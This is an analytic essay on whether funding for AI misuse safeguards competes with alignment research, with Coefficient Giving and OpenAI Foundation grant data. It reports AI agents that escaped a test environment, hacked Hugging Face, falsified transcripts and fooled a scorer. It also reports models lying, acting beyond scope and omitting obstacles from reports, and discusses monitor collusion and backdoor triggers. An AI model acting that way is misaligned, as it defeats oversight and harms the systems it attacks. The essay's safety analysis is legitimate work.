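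The other reading focuses on the agents' willingness to carry out an attack they knew was out of bounds. At least 20% of those in the investigators' records showed a clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. Training had encouraged some of this. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their surroundings increasingly often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Alignment researchers had long feared that training for high scores would produce systems that pursue the score by means their developers would forbid. The attack was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

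The proposed engineering fixes also have limits. OpenAI admits that it cannot easily ensure that every training task has a proper solution, and agents working in ordinary offices will meet impossible tasks too. Reducing the number of attackers a hundredfold would still leave seven of the 700. Seven might have been enough, since a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, although it might never have looked without the others' encouragement. Isolation also failed repeatedly. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and closed the known routes out, agents found another route to the internet in less than two days.

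Both readings are right about the cause, because the attack needed both a poorly contained test and agents willing to exploit it. They disagree about which remedy will last. Better containment would probably have stopped this attack, but it becomes less reliable as agents get better at finding unknown flaws. The alignment reading has strong evidence about how the behaviour arose, but weaker evidence about how bad it was. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive people, and there is no evidence that they had a lasting aim beyond passing the test. Still, they planned for days, cooperated and knowingly exceeded their instructions, so funders can no longer treat such behaviour as a problem for the future.

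### Releases since the attack

OpenAI turned the incident into tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than two months later, has a section on whether the model declines a planted opportunity to cheat during difficult ExploitGym problems, and another on unintended messages between agents.

The underlying tendency persisted in the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but cancelled. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes a milder explanation from OpenAI, that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling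 users what work it had done. Both accounts describe an alignment failure serious enough for OpenAI to cancel the release.

Later releases have had mixed results. In October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about what had blocked its work. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November, more often leave out the obstacles they met when they describe their work, and that OpenAI is investigating why. The company can evidently improve this behaviour in one model, but it cannot yet reliably carry the improvement over to the next. It has also relied on containment, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

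### Whether work on today's products counts

Companies have a strong incentive to fix misalignment that ruins their products. Some critics within AI safety think this weakens the case for charitable funding of much current alignment research. They describe a "projection problem" in which researchers start with a danger from future superintelligent systems, project it onto today's chatbots, and end up doing work that a company's product-safety team would do anyway.

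The critics think it confuses a system that has harmful aims of its own with one whose training simply did not work. If a researcher places a model in an invented dilemma with conflicting goals, the model has to choose one, and an alarming choice may show only that it can reason through the story. The critics also think current models are too inconsistent to carry out a long deception, so experiments that look for one reveal little.

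The second mistake is to spend safety money on testing and monitoring products, which companies will fund anyway because it makes the products easier to sell. The critics compare this with a charity that worries about dangerous driverless cars and pays to make today's cars safer. The work is useful, but it mainly helps the cars spread. They add that researchers can win more attention and funding by mentioning extinction than by doing careful work on how models function.

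The July attack weakens the first objection. Nobody had written a story for those agents about escaping or deceiving a scorer, and they worked together for days. One person who discussed the critics' argument suggested a stricter question, which was whether a misaligned model could stay in use and gain power. In July it mostly could not. The agents' runs ended, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the internal model that did most of the hacking. But the keys those agents left behind let agents running on another model regain administrator access a week later, so shutting down the first group did not remove everything it had gained.

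The usual reply to the critics is that researchers can experiment only on current systems. A theorist could have predicted that a model might behave well just because it recognised a test, but it took experiments on real models to show that this happens and that it can distort a study that reports a thirtyfold improvement. If researchers waited for more dangerous systems, they would learn such lessons when mistakes do more harm.

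That reply justifies experiments on current models, but the objection to a foundation paying for them still holds for much of the work. OpenAI will try to stop GPT-6.2 from leaving obstacles out of its reports whether or not a charity helps, because customers dislike being misled. A foundation can ask whether a project's findings would still matter if the company withdrew the model next month. A fix for one model's habit of flattering users probably wouldn't matter then, but a way to tell whether training has made a model more honest or only better at recognising tests would. A company in a hurry to release a product has less reason to look for such a method, since the results might delay the release.

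## Where the two kinds of work help or harm each other

Some projects reduce both misuse and misalignment risk, while others may reduce one and increase the other. The comparison so far has left this out by treating every project as work on only one risk. If enough good projects reduced both, funders would have much less to disagree about.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan covers misuse and misalignment in separate chapters but takes much the same steps in both. Shah and colleagues propose to train the model to behave well, add monitoring and access limits in case the training fails, and have testers attack the result. The testers play a malicious customer when checking for misuse, and when checking for misalignment they retrain or prompt the model to attempt harm and see how far it gets. Whether a method serves both purposes depends largely on how well it works when the adversary is the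 model instead of a customer.

### The shared methods

Classifiers built to stop misuse are most useful against misaligned models when they block a harmful action regardless of who wanted it. A classifier that stops a model from writing code to break into a server can work whether a customer asked for the code or an agent decided to write it. OpenAI had switched off its hacking classifiers in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a misuse safeguard might have hindered the misaligned agents in that test. Engineers can also reuse the layered design, in which a monitor that needs little compute passes doubtful cases to one that needs more.

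However, a classifier is itself an AI model, so it might collude with a misaligned model it is checking, whereas a human attacker has to fool it. Shah and colleagues suggest using models too weak to collude as judges. With stronger judges, developers can plant fake misbehaviour among real records to test whether the judge reports it. They can also paraphrase a model's output before the judge reads it, which would disrupt hidden signals. Collusion would be hard to keep up, because a judge that reported even half of the bad behaviour would probably expose the model.

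The advice to use weak judges conflicts with the finding in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, 2025) that capable general models detect misuse better than specialised systems do. The comparison left out Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which were not publicly available. If the finding holds for them too, companies will have reason to use their most capable models as monitors. Those models would be good at catching malicious customers but also the most able to collude.

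When a company suspects a customer of misuse, it can end the conversation, and a mistake does little more than annoy the customer. When a company monitors an agent over time, stopping it halfway through a job can itself cause harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where something still has to steer after the company cuts off the faulty driving system. An agent could also make itself hard to replace, so they propose regular drills in which a safer system takes over.

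Copies of a misaligned model share the same weights, so catching one is evidence about all of them, while catching a malicious customer stops only that customer. But a trick that gets one copy past the monitor will probably work for the others too, so Greenblatt's assumption that each request has an independent chance of detection is even less plausible for copies of one model than for human attackers.

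Developers can use probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, as well as for questions about pathogens. They can write thousands of dangerous questions to train a misuse probe, but they have far fewer examples in which they can be sure a model is deceiving them. Customers can affect the model's internal activity only through the text they send, whereas training changes it directly, so a model rewarded for not setting off the probe may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to check a model with different techniques from those used to train it.

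Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data limits a misaligned model as well as a terrorist, and it still gives some protection if someone steals the weights. But it does not change the model's aims. Developers also cannot easily filter out abilities that agents need for ordinary programming, such as finding flaws in software. The agents used those abilities against Hugging Face. To guard against misalignment, researchers might instead filter out descriptions of tests and monitors. One candidate is the paper that led the July agents to expect a second check, though an agent might still find it online.

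Training a model to resist manipulated inputs protects against jailbreaks and against outsiders who take over an agent by hiding instructions in a document. In both cases, testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train it to behave well on them. This works less well if the model is deceptive, because it may misbehave only on inputs that no tester can produce. For example, it could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could work them out.

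Researchers may get around this by altering the model's internal activity during training, as if it had already seen the trigger. Latent adversarial training, as this technique is called, appears in both chapters of the Google DeepMind plan, so research on it could serve both fields. One risk is that the altered activity might amount to a belief that the developer wants the bad action. Image recognition is also a discouraging precedent. Shah and colleagues cite a count of more than 9,000 papers on manipulated inputs, yet an attacker who can inspect an image classifier can still fool it easily.

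While models are weak, the same safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, can address both misuse and misalignment, because a model that could not cause severe harm if it tried is safe from both dangers. However, a low test score is weaker evidence against misalignment than against misuse, because a misaligned model could fail on purpose. For a stronger model, a company can argue that its staff would notice harmful actions and stop them in time. This resembles the case for misuse safeguards, and many of the same testers could gather the evidence. But the company may also want to argue that training gave the model the right aims, or that researchers understand its internal workings well enough to rule out harm. Misuse testing contributes little to either argument, and Shah and colleagues say that the field is far from being able to make the second.

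Protecting model weights may be the clearest overlap. Strict limits on who and what can copy the weights would hinder both a thief and a model that tried to copy itself to another computer. Checking customers' identities, by contrast, does nothing about a misaligned model.

### An experiment on both problems

Few experiments test one method against both misuse and misalignment. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants its models to have. They used these to train a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. To isolate the effect of the values, they trained a second add-on using similar documents about careful work that had no ethical content, and subtracted its effect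 from that of the first. None of the training documents contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

The add-on helped with both misuse and misalignment. It raised the main test model's rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points against attackers who worked up to a dangerous request over several messages. In simulated office jobs, where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, the add-on almost eliminated the leaks.

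Transfer from misuse defences to alignment was weaker. Lowet and Kurzeja also tried a simple misuse defence that pushes the model's internal activity towards refusal. It improved several measures of misalignment, but was less effective in the office jobs and against the longer attacks. They had first tried training on examples of successful and failed jailbreaks, but this generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. These results suggest that training a model in good values does more to prevent misuse than training it to refuse does to improve alignment.

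The evidence is limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters. The add-on made the main test model worse at programming, and the model refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Lowet and Kurzeja acknowledge that misalignment is harder to assess because a model may recognise a test. Their experiment therefore supports transfer for bad behaviour that a tester can see, but provides little evidence about a capable model that hides its aims.

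### Transfer as a reason to work on safeguards

In the 2025 discussion of Anthropic's job advertisement, one participant thought the main reason to work on misuse safeguards was that the work would transfer to alignment. The participant expected this to be true of the policy and politics around safeguards as well as the methods. For example, a company that already monitors its models for misuse may find it easier to start monitoring them for misalignment, and a government that already inspects misuse safeguards may find it easier to inspect safeguards against misalignment too.

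The participant had no firm view on how much one more person's work on misuse safeguards would transfer to misalignment. They thought someone could reasonably claim that it helped about as much as fairly thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment team. The claim was stronger if the person deliberately worked on transfer or on safeguards directly relevant to misalignment.

A person worried about misalignment can accept that claim and still follow the participant's advice to choose the alignment team by default. Let k be the benefit to alignment from one more safeguards researcher, as a fraction of the benefit from one more alignment researcher:

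value of a safeguards researcher = value against misuse + k × value of an alignment researcher

Someone who cares only about misalignment places no value on reducing misuse. If safeguards work does half as much against misalignment as the same amount of alignment research (k = 1/2), she should choose safeguards only if she would be more than twice as productive there.

A funder who cares about both dangers might reach a different answer. In the hypothetical comparison where safeguards reach only a quarter of misuse risk, an alignment researcher is worth three times as much as a safeguards researcher if both fields have the same number of people. The two are worth the same if the safeguards researcher also reduces misalignment risk two thirds as much as the alignment researcher does (k = 2/3) and alignment work has no effect on misuse. That much transfer is plausible for someone who builds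 monitors for agents and tests them on models trained to evade detection, but not for someone who tunes a virology classifier.

### How alignment could make misuse worse

So far, the worst outcome of an alignment project has been that it does nothing about misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it can increase misuse, because a system that reliably obeys is more useful to a malicious person. Their argument concerns AGI and has four main premises:

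1. AGI would surpass humans at virtually all intellectual work and could become powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. A misaligned AGI might well take power from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. An AGI aligned with a group of people would pursue what they wanted, even if they wanted to dominate everyone else.
4. Nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that does not reliably do what he wants, so catastrophic misuse generally requires a fair degree of alignment.

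If all four premises are true, better alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely and a takeover by people using AI more likely, other things being equal. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign illustrates the fourth premise on a small scale. The spies had to check the model's false claims, and a more honest model would have saved them that work.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict can be avoided. An AGI aligned with everyone's interests would leave nobody out, and a partly aligned system might be safe enough to prevent a takeover without being controllable enough for a dictator. But they doubt that such arrangements would last, because a person with enough access to a model can use the same alignment techniques to give it new aims.

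Some people worry most about techniques that make a model more useful or easier to control. Training on human or AI feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also helps people with bad aims. The same training usually teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but people can jailbreak it or cheaply retrain it. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to alter traits such as honesty, gives whoever runs the model even finer control. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, can help a developer fix a misaligned system, but it also lets a new owner repurpose a safe one.

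Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness a good candidate for avoiding the conflict, because it keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it without giving anyone new ways to direct the system. They also see promise in methods that contain a system whatever its aims, and in giving systems limited goals instead of goals they could pursue forever. Robustness can still do harm if the system's original aims were bad, because a system that resists a terrorist's changes may also resist its developer's.

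The argument that alignment research can aid misuse is strongest when the people misusing a model also control it. A terrorist with an ordinary account gains less from the research, because customers pay for obedient models and companies already build them. One more researcher funded by a foundation may add little to that obedience, especially if she studies how to detect deception.

Alignment research can be worth funding even where the conflict is real, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept. In the invented example, doubling alignment research removes 0.3 percentage points of risk. The doubling would do net harm only if it also raised the risk of catastrophic misuse by more than 0.3 points, from 2% to above 2.3%.

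A funder persuaded by the argument should still not move money from alignment to virology classifiers, because those classifiers do little against people who control a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour governance, such as outside risk assessments and measures to slow the race between developers, because it can often reduce the risk of misalignment or misuse without increasing the other.

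### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Governments and companies can already misuse alignment techniques without AGI. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that these techniques will serve whatever values their owner chooses, which makes them useful for censorship and for manipulating opinion. They call this misuse when the result violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

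They trace the problem through each stage of a model's development. Chinese companies remove politically sensitive material from training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Once a model is in use, a filter can remove its answers. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, changes to Grok's hidden instructions apparently made it promote Elon Musk's political views.

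Ball and Hackemann address alignment researchers, but most of these methods also serve as misuse safeguards. Filtering, refusal training and classifiers can withhold a historical fact as easily as a recipe for a weapon. Progress against jailbreaks makes such censorship worse, because people can use jailbreaks to get round it. A funder therefore cannot avoid the censorship problem by moving money from alignment to safeguards.

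Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue. They cite reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, the help that unguarded models could give criminals and terrorists, and the growing danger from systems that act with little supervision. They would rather make censorship easier to detect and escape, with independent audits, tests for suppressed information, and competition between models from different companies and countries.

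Their reply is convincing as a case for continuing the research, since governments that censor already have workable methods and can ban foreign models outright. It is less convincing as a case for publishing every improvement. A cheaper classifier lowers costs for censors as well as careful companies, so a funder has to judge whether publishing it would do more to prevent weapons or to suppress speech.

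### What a project should count towards

A funder can classify a proposal by asking the applicant to describe two attacks. In one, a person uses a well-behaved model to cause serious harm. In the other, the model pursues harm that nobody requested and has information about how the company usually checks it. The project counts as misuse work if its success would make the person's attack harder, and as alignment work if its success would make the model's attack less likely or less damaging.

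The applicant should also name an experiment that could disprove the claim. For alignment research, the experiment must use a model that has an incentive to defeat the method and some ability to do so. Testers can create such a model by training it to evade a monitor. A proposal to stop jailbreaks should not count as alignment research just because its introduction mentions deceptive models.

| Project | Hinders a malicious person? | Hinders a misaligned model? | Counts towards |
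|---|---|---|---|
| Tune a virology classifier | Yes | Very little | Misuse |
| Find out whether training made a model honest or only better at spotting tests | Very little | Yes | Alignment |
| Prevent unauthorised copying of model weights | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Build a monitor for agents and test it on models trained to evade it | Yes, if he works through an agent | Yes | Both |
| Make a model follow long instructions more exactly for customers | No, and it may help him | Not by itself | Neither |

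The funder should then subtract any harm. If a project lets whoever controls a model steer it much more precisely, the applicant should explain who could use the result and what would stop them.

A project that serves both fields can be counted twice in a budget. If a foundation records the full cost of a $1 million monitoring project under both misuse and alignment, it will appear to have spent $2 million. It can avoid this by dividing the cost between the two according to how much it expects the project to reduce each risk.

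## Whether the two fields compete for grant money

Critics of misuse work say that it draws effort away from alignment. For grant money, this would mean that alignment researchers receive less than they would if funders spent less on misuse, an effect called crowding out. Grant records show what each field received, but not what alignment would have received otherwise, so anyone testing the claim has to estimate that amount.

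### What crowding out would look like

Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget of $100 million a year and gives $80 million to alignment research and $20 million to misuse safeguards. If it raises misuse grants to $40 million, alignment grants must fall to $60 million. Crowding out is easy to see in this case because the extra $20 million for misuse comes directly from alignment.

Competition is harder to see when the budget grows. Suppose the budget doubles to $200 million and the foundation gives $160 million to alignment and $40 million to misuse. Both fields get twice as much as before, but alignment may still have received less than it otherwise would have. If misuse grants had stayed at $20 million, the foundation might have given alignment $180 million, or it might have left the extra $20 million unspent because it had run out of alignment proposals it liked. The actual grants are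 the same in both cases, so an outsider needs to know whether the foundation was turning away good alignment projects for lack of money.

An earmarked budget is money that the donor has restricted to one use. If a donor gives the foundation $20 million for biosecurity alone, none of it could have gone to alignment. The gift may even help alignment, because the foundation can move $20 million of its own unrestricted money from biosecurity to alignment. Biosecurity would then receive the same total as before, and the records would not show that a biosecurity donor had paid for the increase in alignment funding.

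A fall in alignment grants does not prove that misuse work took the money either. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder of AI safety projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Biosecurity grants from other funders were growing fast at the time. But according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fund's managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, a reason unrelated to biosecurity.

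### Growth at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2026, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave totals for its grants in both areas. In the table, "fieldbuilding" means recruiting and training people and helping new organisations start.

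| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the full year | Over $150 million by early September | Periods differ |

Funding for both areas slightly more than doubled in 2025, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The 2026 figures are not directly comparable because one is a full-year forecast and the other a part-year total. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would total about $217 million for the year, and the ratio would be about 4.6 to 1. If they stopped in September, it would be 6.7 to 1. Neither calculation is reliable because large grants arrive in bursts. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI category, more than in all of 2025.

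Growth in biosecurity funding could have cost AI safety at most $35 million in 2025, the amount by which biosecurity funding rose from 2024. If all of that had gone to the AI category instead, the AI total would have been $386 million, a tenth higher than it was.

The true cost was probably smaller, because money does not seem to limit this funder. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. It is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which a foundation short of cash would be unlikely to do. When its biosecurity team called for proposals in the spring of 2026, it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. By September it had directed more than $150 million, and its AI grants were also accelerating.

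This account comes from the funder, which has an interest in encouraging applicants in every field. The funder also expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so that it can concentrate on the projects it considers most important. An alignment researcher whose proposal is one of those rejected cannot easily tell whether a smaller biosecurity programme would have changed the decision.

Over a long enough period, any fortune is a fixed budget, so a dollar that Tuna and Moskovitz spend on biosecurity in 2026 cannot go to alignment in 2031. This matters less if other donors arrive in the meantime, and Coefficient Giving thinks a wave of them may be coming. It also values money spent now more than money spent in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand.

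Anyone who checked these trends in Coefficient Giving's public grants database could reach the wrong conclusion. As of 1 November, Manifund found that the database listed $324.3 million from the main AI fund in 2025 but only $240.6 million so far in 2026. With biosecurity grants rising, this would look like displacement. However, the database left out three of the year's AI grants:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made
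- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research
- $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety

Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as all the 2026 grants listed for that fund.

### Why the ratio does not compare alignment with misuse

The 5.4 to 1 figure is not the ratio of alignment to misuse, because the AI category includes work that can serve both fields. A student trained on a fieldbuilding grant may end up building misuse classifiers, and security work such as protecting model weights serves both fields.

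The biosecurity category is just as mixed. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals covers attackers who use AI, AI systems that might themselves use biotechnology to do harm, and accidents by well-meaning scientists, such as the creation of mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. The category does not cover cyberattacks. Grant records also leave out the classifiers and account monitoring that AI companies pay for themselves, which are much of the work on misuse.

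Which field received more money in 2025 depends on how the grants are classified, as two invented breakdowns show. If 60% of the AI category went to alignment research and 40% of biosecurity funding went to preventing AI misuse, alignment received eight times as much as misuse protection. If 30% of the AI category went to alignment research, another 20% went to misuse protection, and all biosecurity funding counts as misuse protection, then misuse protection received $135 million and alignment received $105 million.

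### The OpenAI Foundation's wider programme

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could eventually outspend every other AI safety funder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, puts the Foundation's stake in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation has pledged $25 billion over the coming years to "AI resilience" and to life sciences and curing disease.

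The OpenAI Foundation has made few earlier alignment grants that the new programme could displace. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for aligning systems much more capable than people. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to 208 non-profits under a programme for community organisations.

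The resilience programme began with three areas. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, listed biosecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on children in March 2026. By June the Foundation had added cybersecurity. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the resulting programme, which Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left his research job to run:

- **Bio-resilience:** keeping dangerous expertise and materials from attackers, detecting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medicines.
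- **Cyber-resilience:** helping important organisations that cannot afford strong defences of their own.
- **AI model safety:** alignment research, independent testing, and ways to verify that companies deploy their models safely.
- **Young people:** research on how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development.

The biological and cyber work is mostly downstream defence. The model safety area includes both alignment and testing, and the research on young people belongs to neither field. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle".

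Alignment researchers could still receive more money from a smaller share, because the total budget is much larger. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. If it divided $130 million equally among the four areas, model safety would get $32.5 million, about 34 times the Berkeley grant.

Zaremba explained his reasons to the journalist Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. He said that nobody can align fire or electricity, so society has to be resilient to the results. He added that even if OpenAI made the safest models in the world, people could still lose their jobs. In his own essay, he points out that cities became safer from fire through hydrants, building codes and fire departments, and from electricity through insulation, circuit breakers and independent testing.

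The comparison with fire is a good argument for downstream defence, because even if OpenAI aligned its own models perfectly, an attacker could use someone else's. It is a poor argument for spending less on alignment, because fire has no aims and does not try to evade the fire brigade, whereas OpenAI's agents spent days in July trying to fool a check on their work. Zaremba warns of this danger in the essay, writing that models could deceive people or pursue goals their designers did not intend. Heath suggests that the word "resilience" implies that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable.

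Zaremba also writes that AI companies are already investing substantial resources in model safety. He still wants the Foundation to support outside institutions, which could run tests that the companies have less reason to pay for.

According to Manifund, the Foundation had not published a list of recipients of its resilience money by 1 November, so outsiders cannot yet tell how it has divided the money. It has also announced grants and commitments for purposes other than misuse or alignment work, including $100 million for life sciences and $250 million for work on jobs and the economy. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million for 163 non-profits that provide community services, arts and local journalism.

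One weak clue about the rest is that the Foundation named a head of bio-resilience in July but was still advertising for a model safety programme officer in November. Biosecurity grants may therefore come sooner.

Grant totals also depend on whether they count commitments or payments. Manifund cites an Inside Philanthropy report from late September that the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes but had paid out just under $200 million. By early December, OpenAI put the Foundation's approved commitments at $1 billion over eight months, with hundreds of millions paid. Comparing one funder's commitments with another's payments could suggest a shift between fields that never happened.

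### Money that can only go to alignment

The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, is earmarked for alignment research. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had passed £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI itself, rather than its Foundation, contributed £5.6 million.

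Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that individual grants usually run from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI said its contribution let the fund support more of the projects that had passed its review, without creating a new programme or affecting how the Institute chose projects. A biosecurity project could not have received this money, so the contribution increased alignment funding unless OpenAI or another backer reduced its alignment spending elsewhere. The fund's total does not show whether any backer did so.

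OpenAI made a much larger pledge in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will provide AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, starting in the United States. The pledge is nominally 133 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, but much of it consists of the company's own products and staff time, which it could not have given to alignment researchers as cash.

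### Sorting the grants

The table below sorts $494 million in funding by a different rule in each row. The total combines the three large AI grants missing from Coefficient Giving's database, its $68 million grant over three years to Epoch AI, its 2026 biosecurity total, and the Alignment Project, worth about $36 million at the exchange rate used in OpenAI's pledge. The last row adds OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge to this total.

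| Rule | Alignment | Misuse | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only safeguards run by AI developers count as misuse work | $276m | $0 | $0 | $218m |
| Biosecurity also counts as misuse work | $276m | $150m | $0 | $68m |
| Work that hinders both malicious people and misaligned AI counts as both | $206m | $0 | $220m | $68m |
| Biosecurity and OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge count as misuse work | $276m | $1,150m | $0 | $68m |

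Under the first rule, misuse gets nothing and alignment gets more than half the money, while under the last, misuse gets four times as much as alignment. The third rule moves Redwood's grant to "both" because its work on AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm whatever its aims, can also produce monitors that catch malicious users. It also moves biosecurity, since an air filter works equally well whether a terrorist or an AI system released the pathogen. Similarly, OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge could count as both, because well-defended hospital computers are harder for a rogue AI agent to break into.

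Some of these placements are guesses. Tsimerman's mathematicians appear under alignment, though they might work on other parts of AI safety. Epoch AI appears under neither field because it gathers public data on AI progress, though people in both fields use it. The sample contains all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity money but less than a third of the AI money it expects to commit in 2026, so no row shows the true balance between the fields.

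Small grants are also hard to assign to one field. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million. Two of them, worth $700,000, pay FAR.AI and Apart Research to test whether models manipulate people. An earlier FAR.AI test found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, and Google then cut the model's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. The change makes it harder to use Gemini to spread violent propaganda, so such testing is misuse work. But a misaligned model might also manipulate people for its own ends, and a funder worried about that could count the tests as alignment work too.

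The other three grants pay for a common format for test results, a campaign to protect Britain's AI safety institutions, and coordination among about 130 organisations. They could help both fields indirectly, but none directly stops an attack by a person or a model. On these judgements, 60% of the money went to misuse and 40% to neither field. A broader classification could count all of it under both.

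### Whether misuse work has displaced alignment grants

Because sorting grants between the two fields is so uncertain, the growth in total funding is better evidence of whether they compete than any ratio. The estimated giving of the 13 AI safety funders in Manifund's table totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. With that much growth, a field can receive more money even if its share falls. For example, if alignment's share had fallen from a half to a third, its grants would still have more than doubled, from about $285 million to $617 million.

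Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that it may have counted some money twice, such as when one funder gives through another. Donors can also move money between funders. For example, Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, so part of that fund's growth came from the same fortune that supports Coefficient Giving. These problems are too small to explain the overall rise, since Coefficient Giving's own AI grants are on course to nearly triple. The totals exclude government biosecurity spending.

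The records show that biosecurity and AI safety grants grew in parallel at Coefficient Giving, with no sign that biosecurity displaced AI safety. AI safety grants might still have grown slightly faster on their own. There is too little evidence to tell whether the two fields compete for money at the OpenAI Foundation, whose choices could soon matter more than any other funder's. Critics who say that misuse work takes grant money from alignment may be describing what would happen under a fixed budget, but the largest funders have not had fixed budgets in these years.

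Rejected proposals would be better evidence. If a foundation turned down alignment projects, citing a lack of money, but funded biosecurity projects that its reviewers had rated lower, that would be a clear case of crowding out. Funders rarely publish such decisions, but they could check their own files.

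## Whether the two fields compete for staff, computing power and attention

Coefficient Giving has plenty of money but says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, meaning the time of its own grantmakers, who investigate proposals and decide which to fund. One person leads its grantmaking on both AI safety and biosecurity, so the two fields compete for that person's time. Coefficient Giving has tried to get more from its staff by shortening investigations and letting a grantmaker approve a typical grant with only one other person's agreement.

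It also says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, misuse work could take people from alignment research even while grants to both fields grow. The size of that loss depends on how many people could do either job and what they would otherwise do.

### Who could do either job

The two fields recruit people with much the same skills. When OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to align systems much smarter than humans, it called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged successful machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Orr's 2025 advertisement for Anthropic's Safeguards team also sought machine-learning engineers and did not ask for safety experience. An engineer who can train a probe to detect questions about pathogens has most of the skills to train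 one that detects deception. Research managers and security engineers can also move between the fields.

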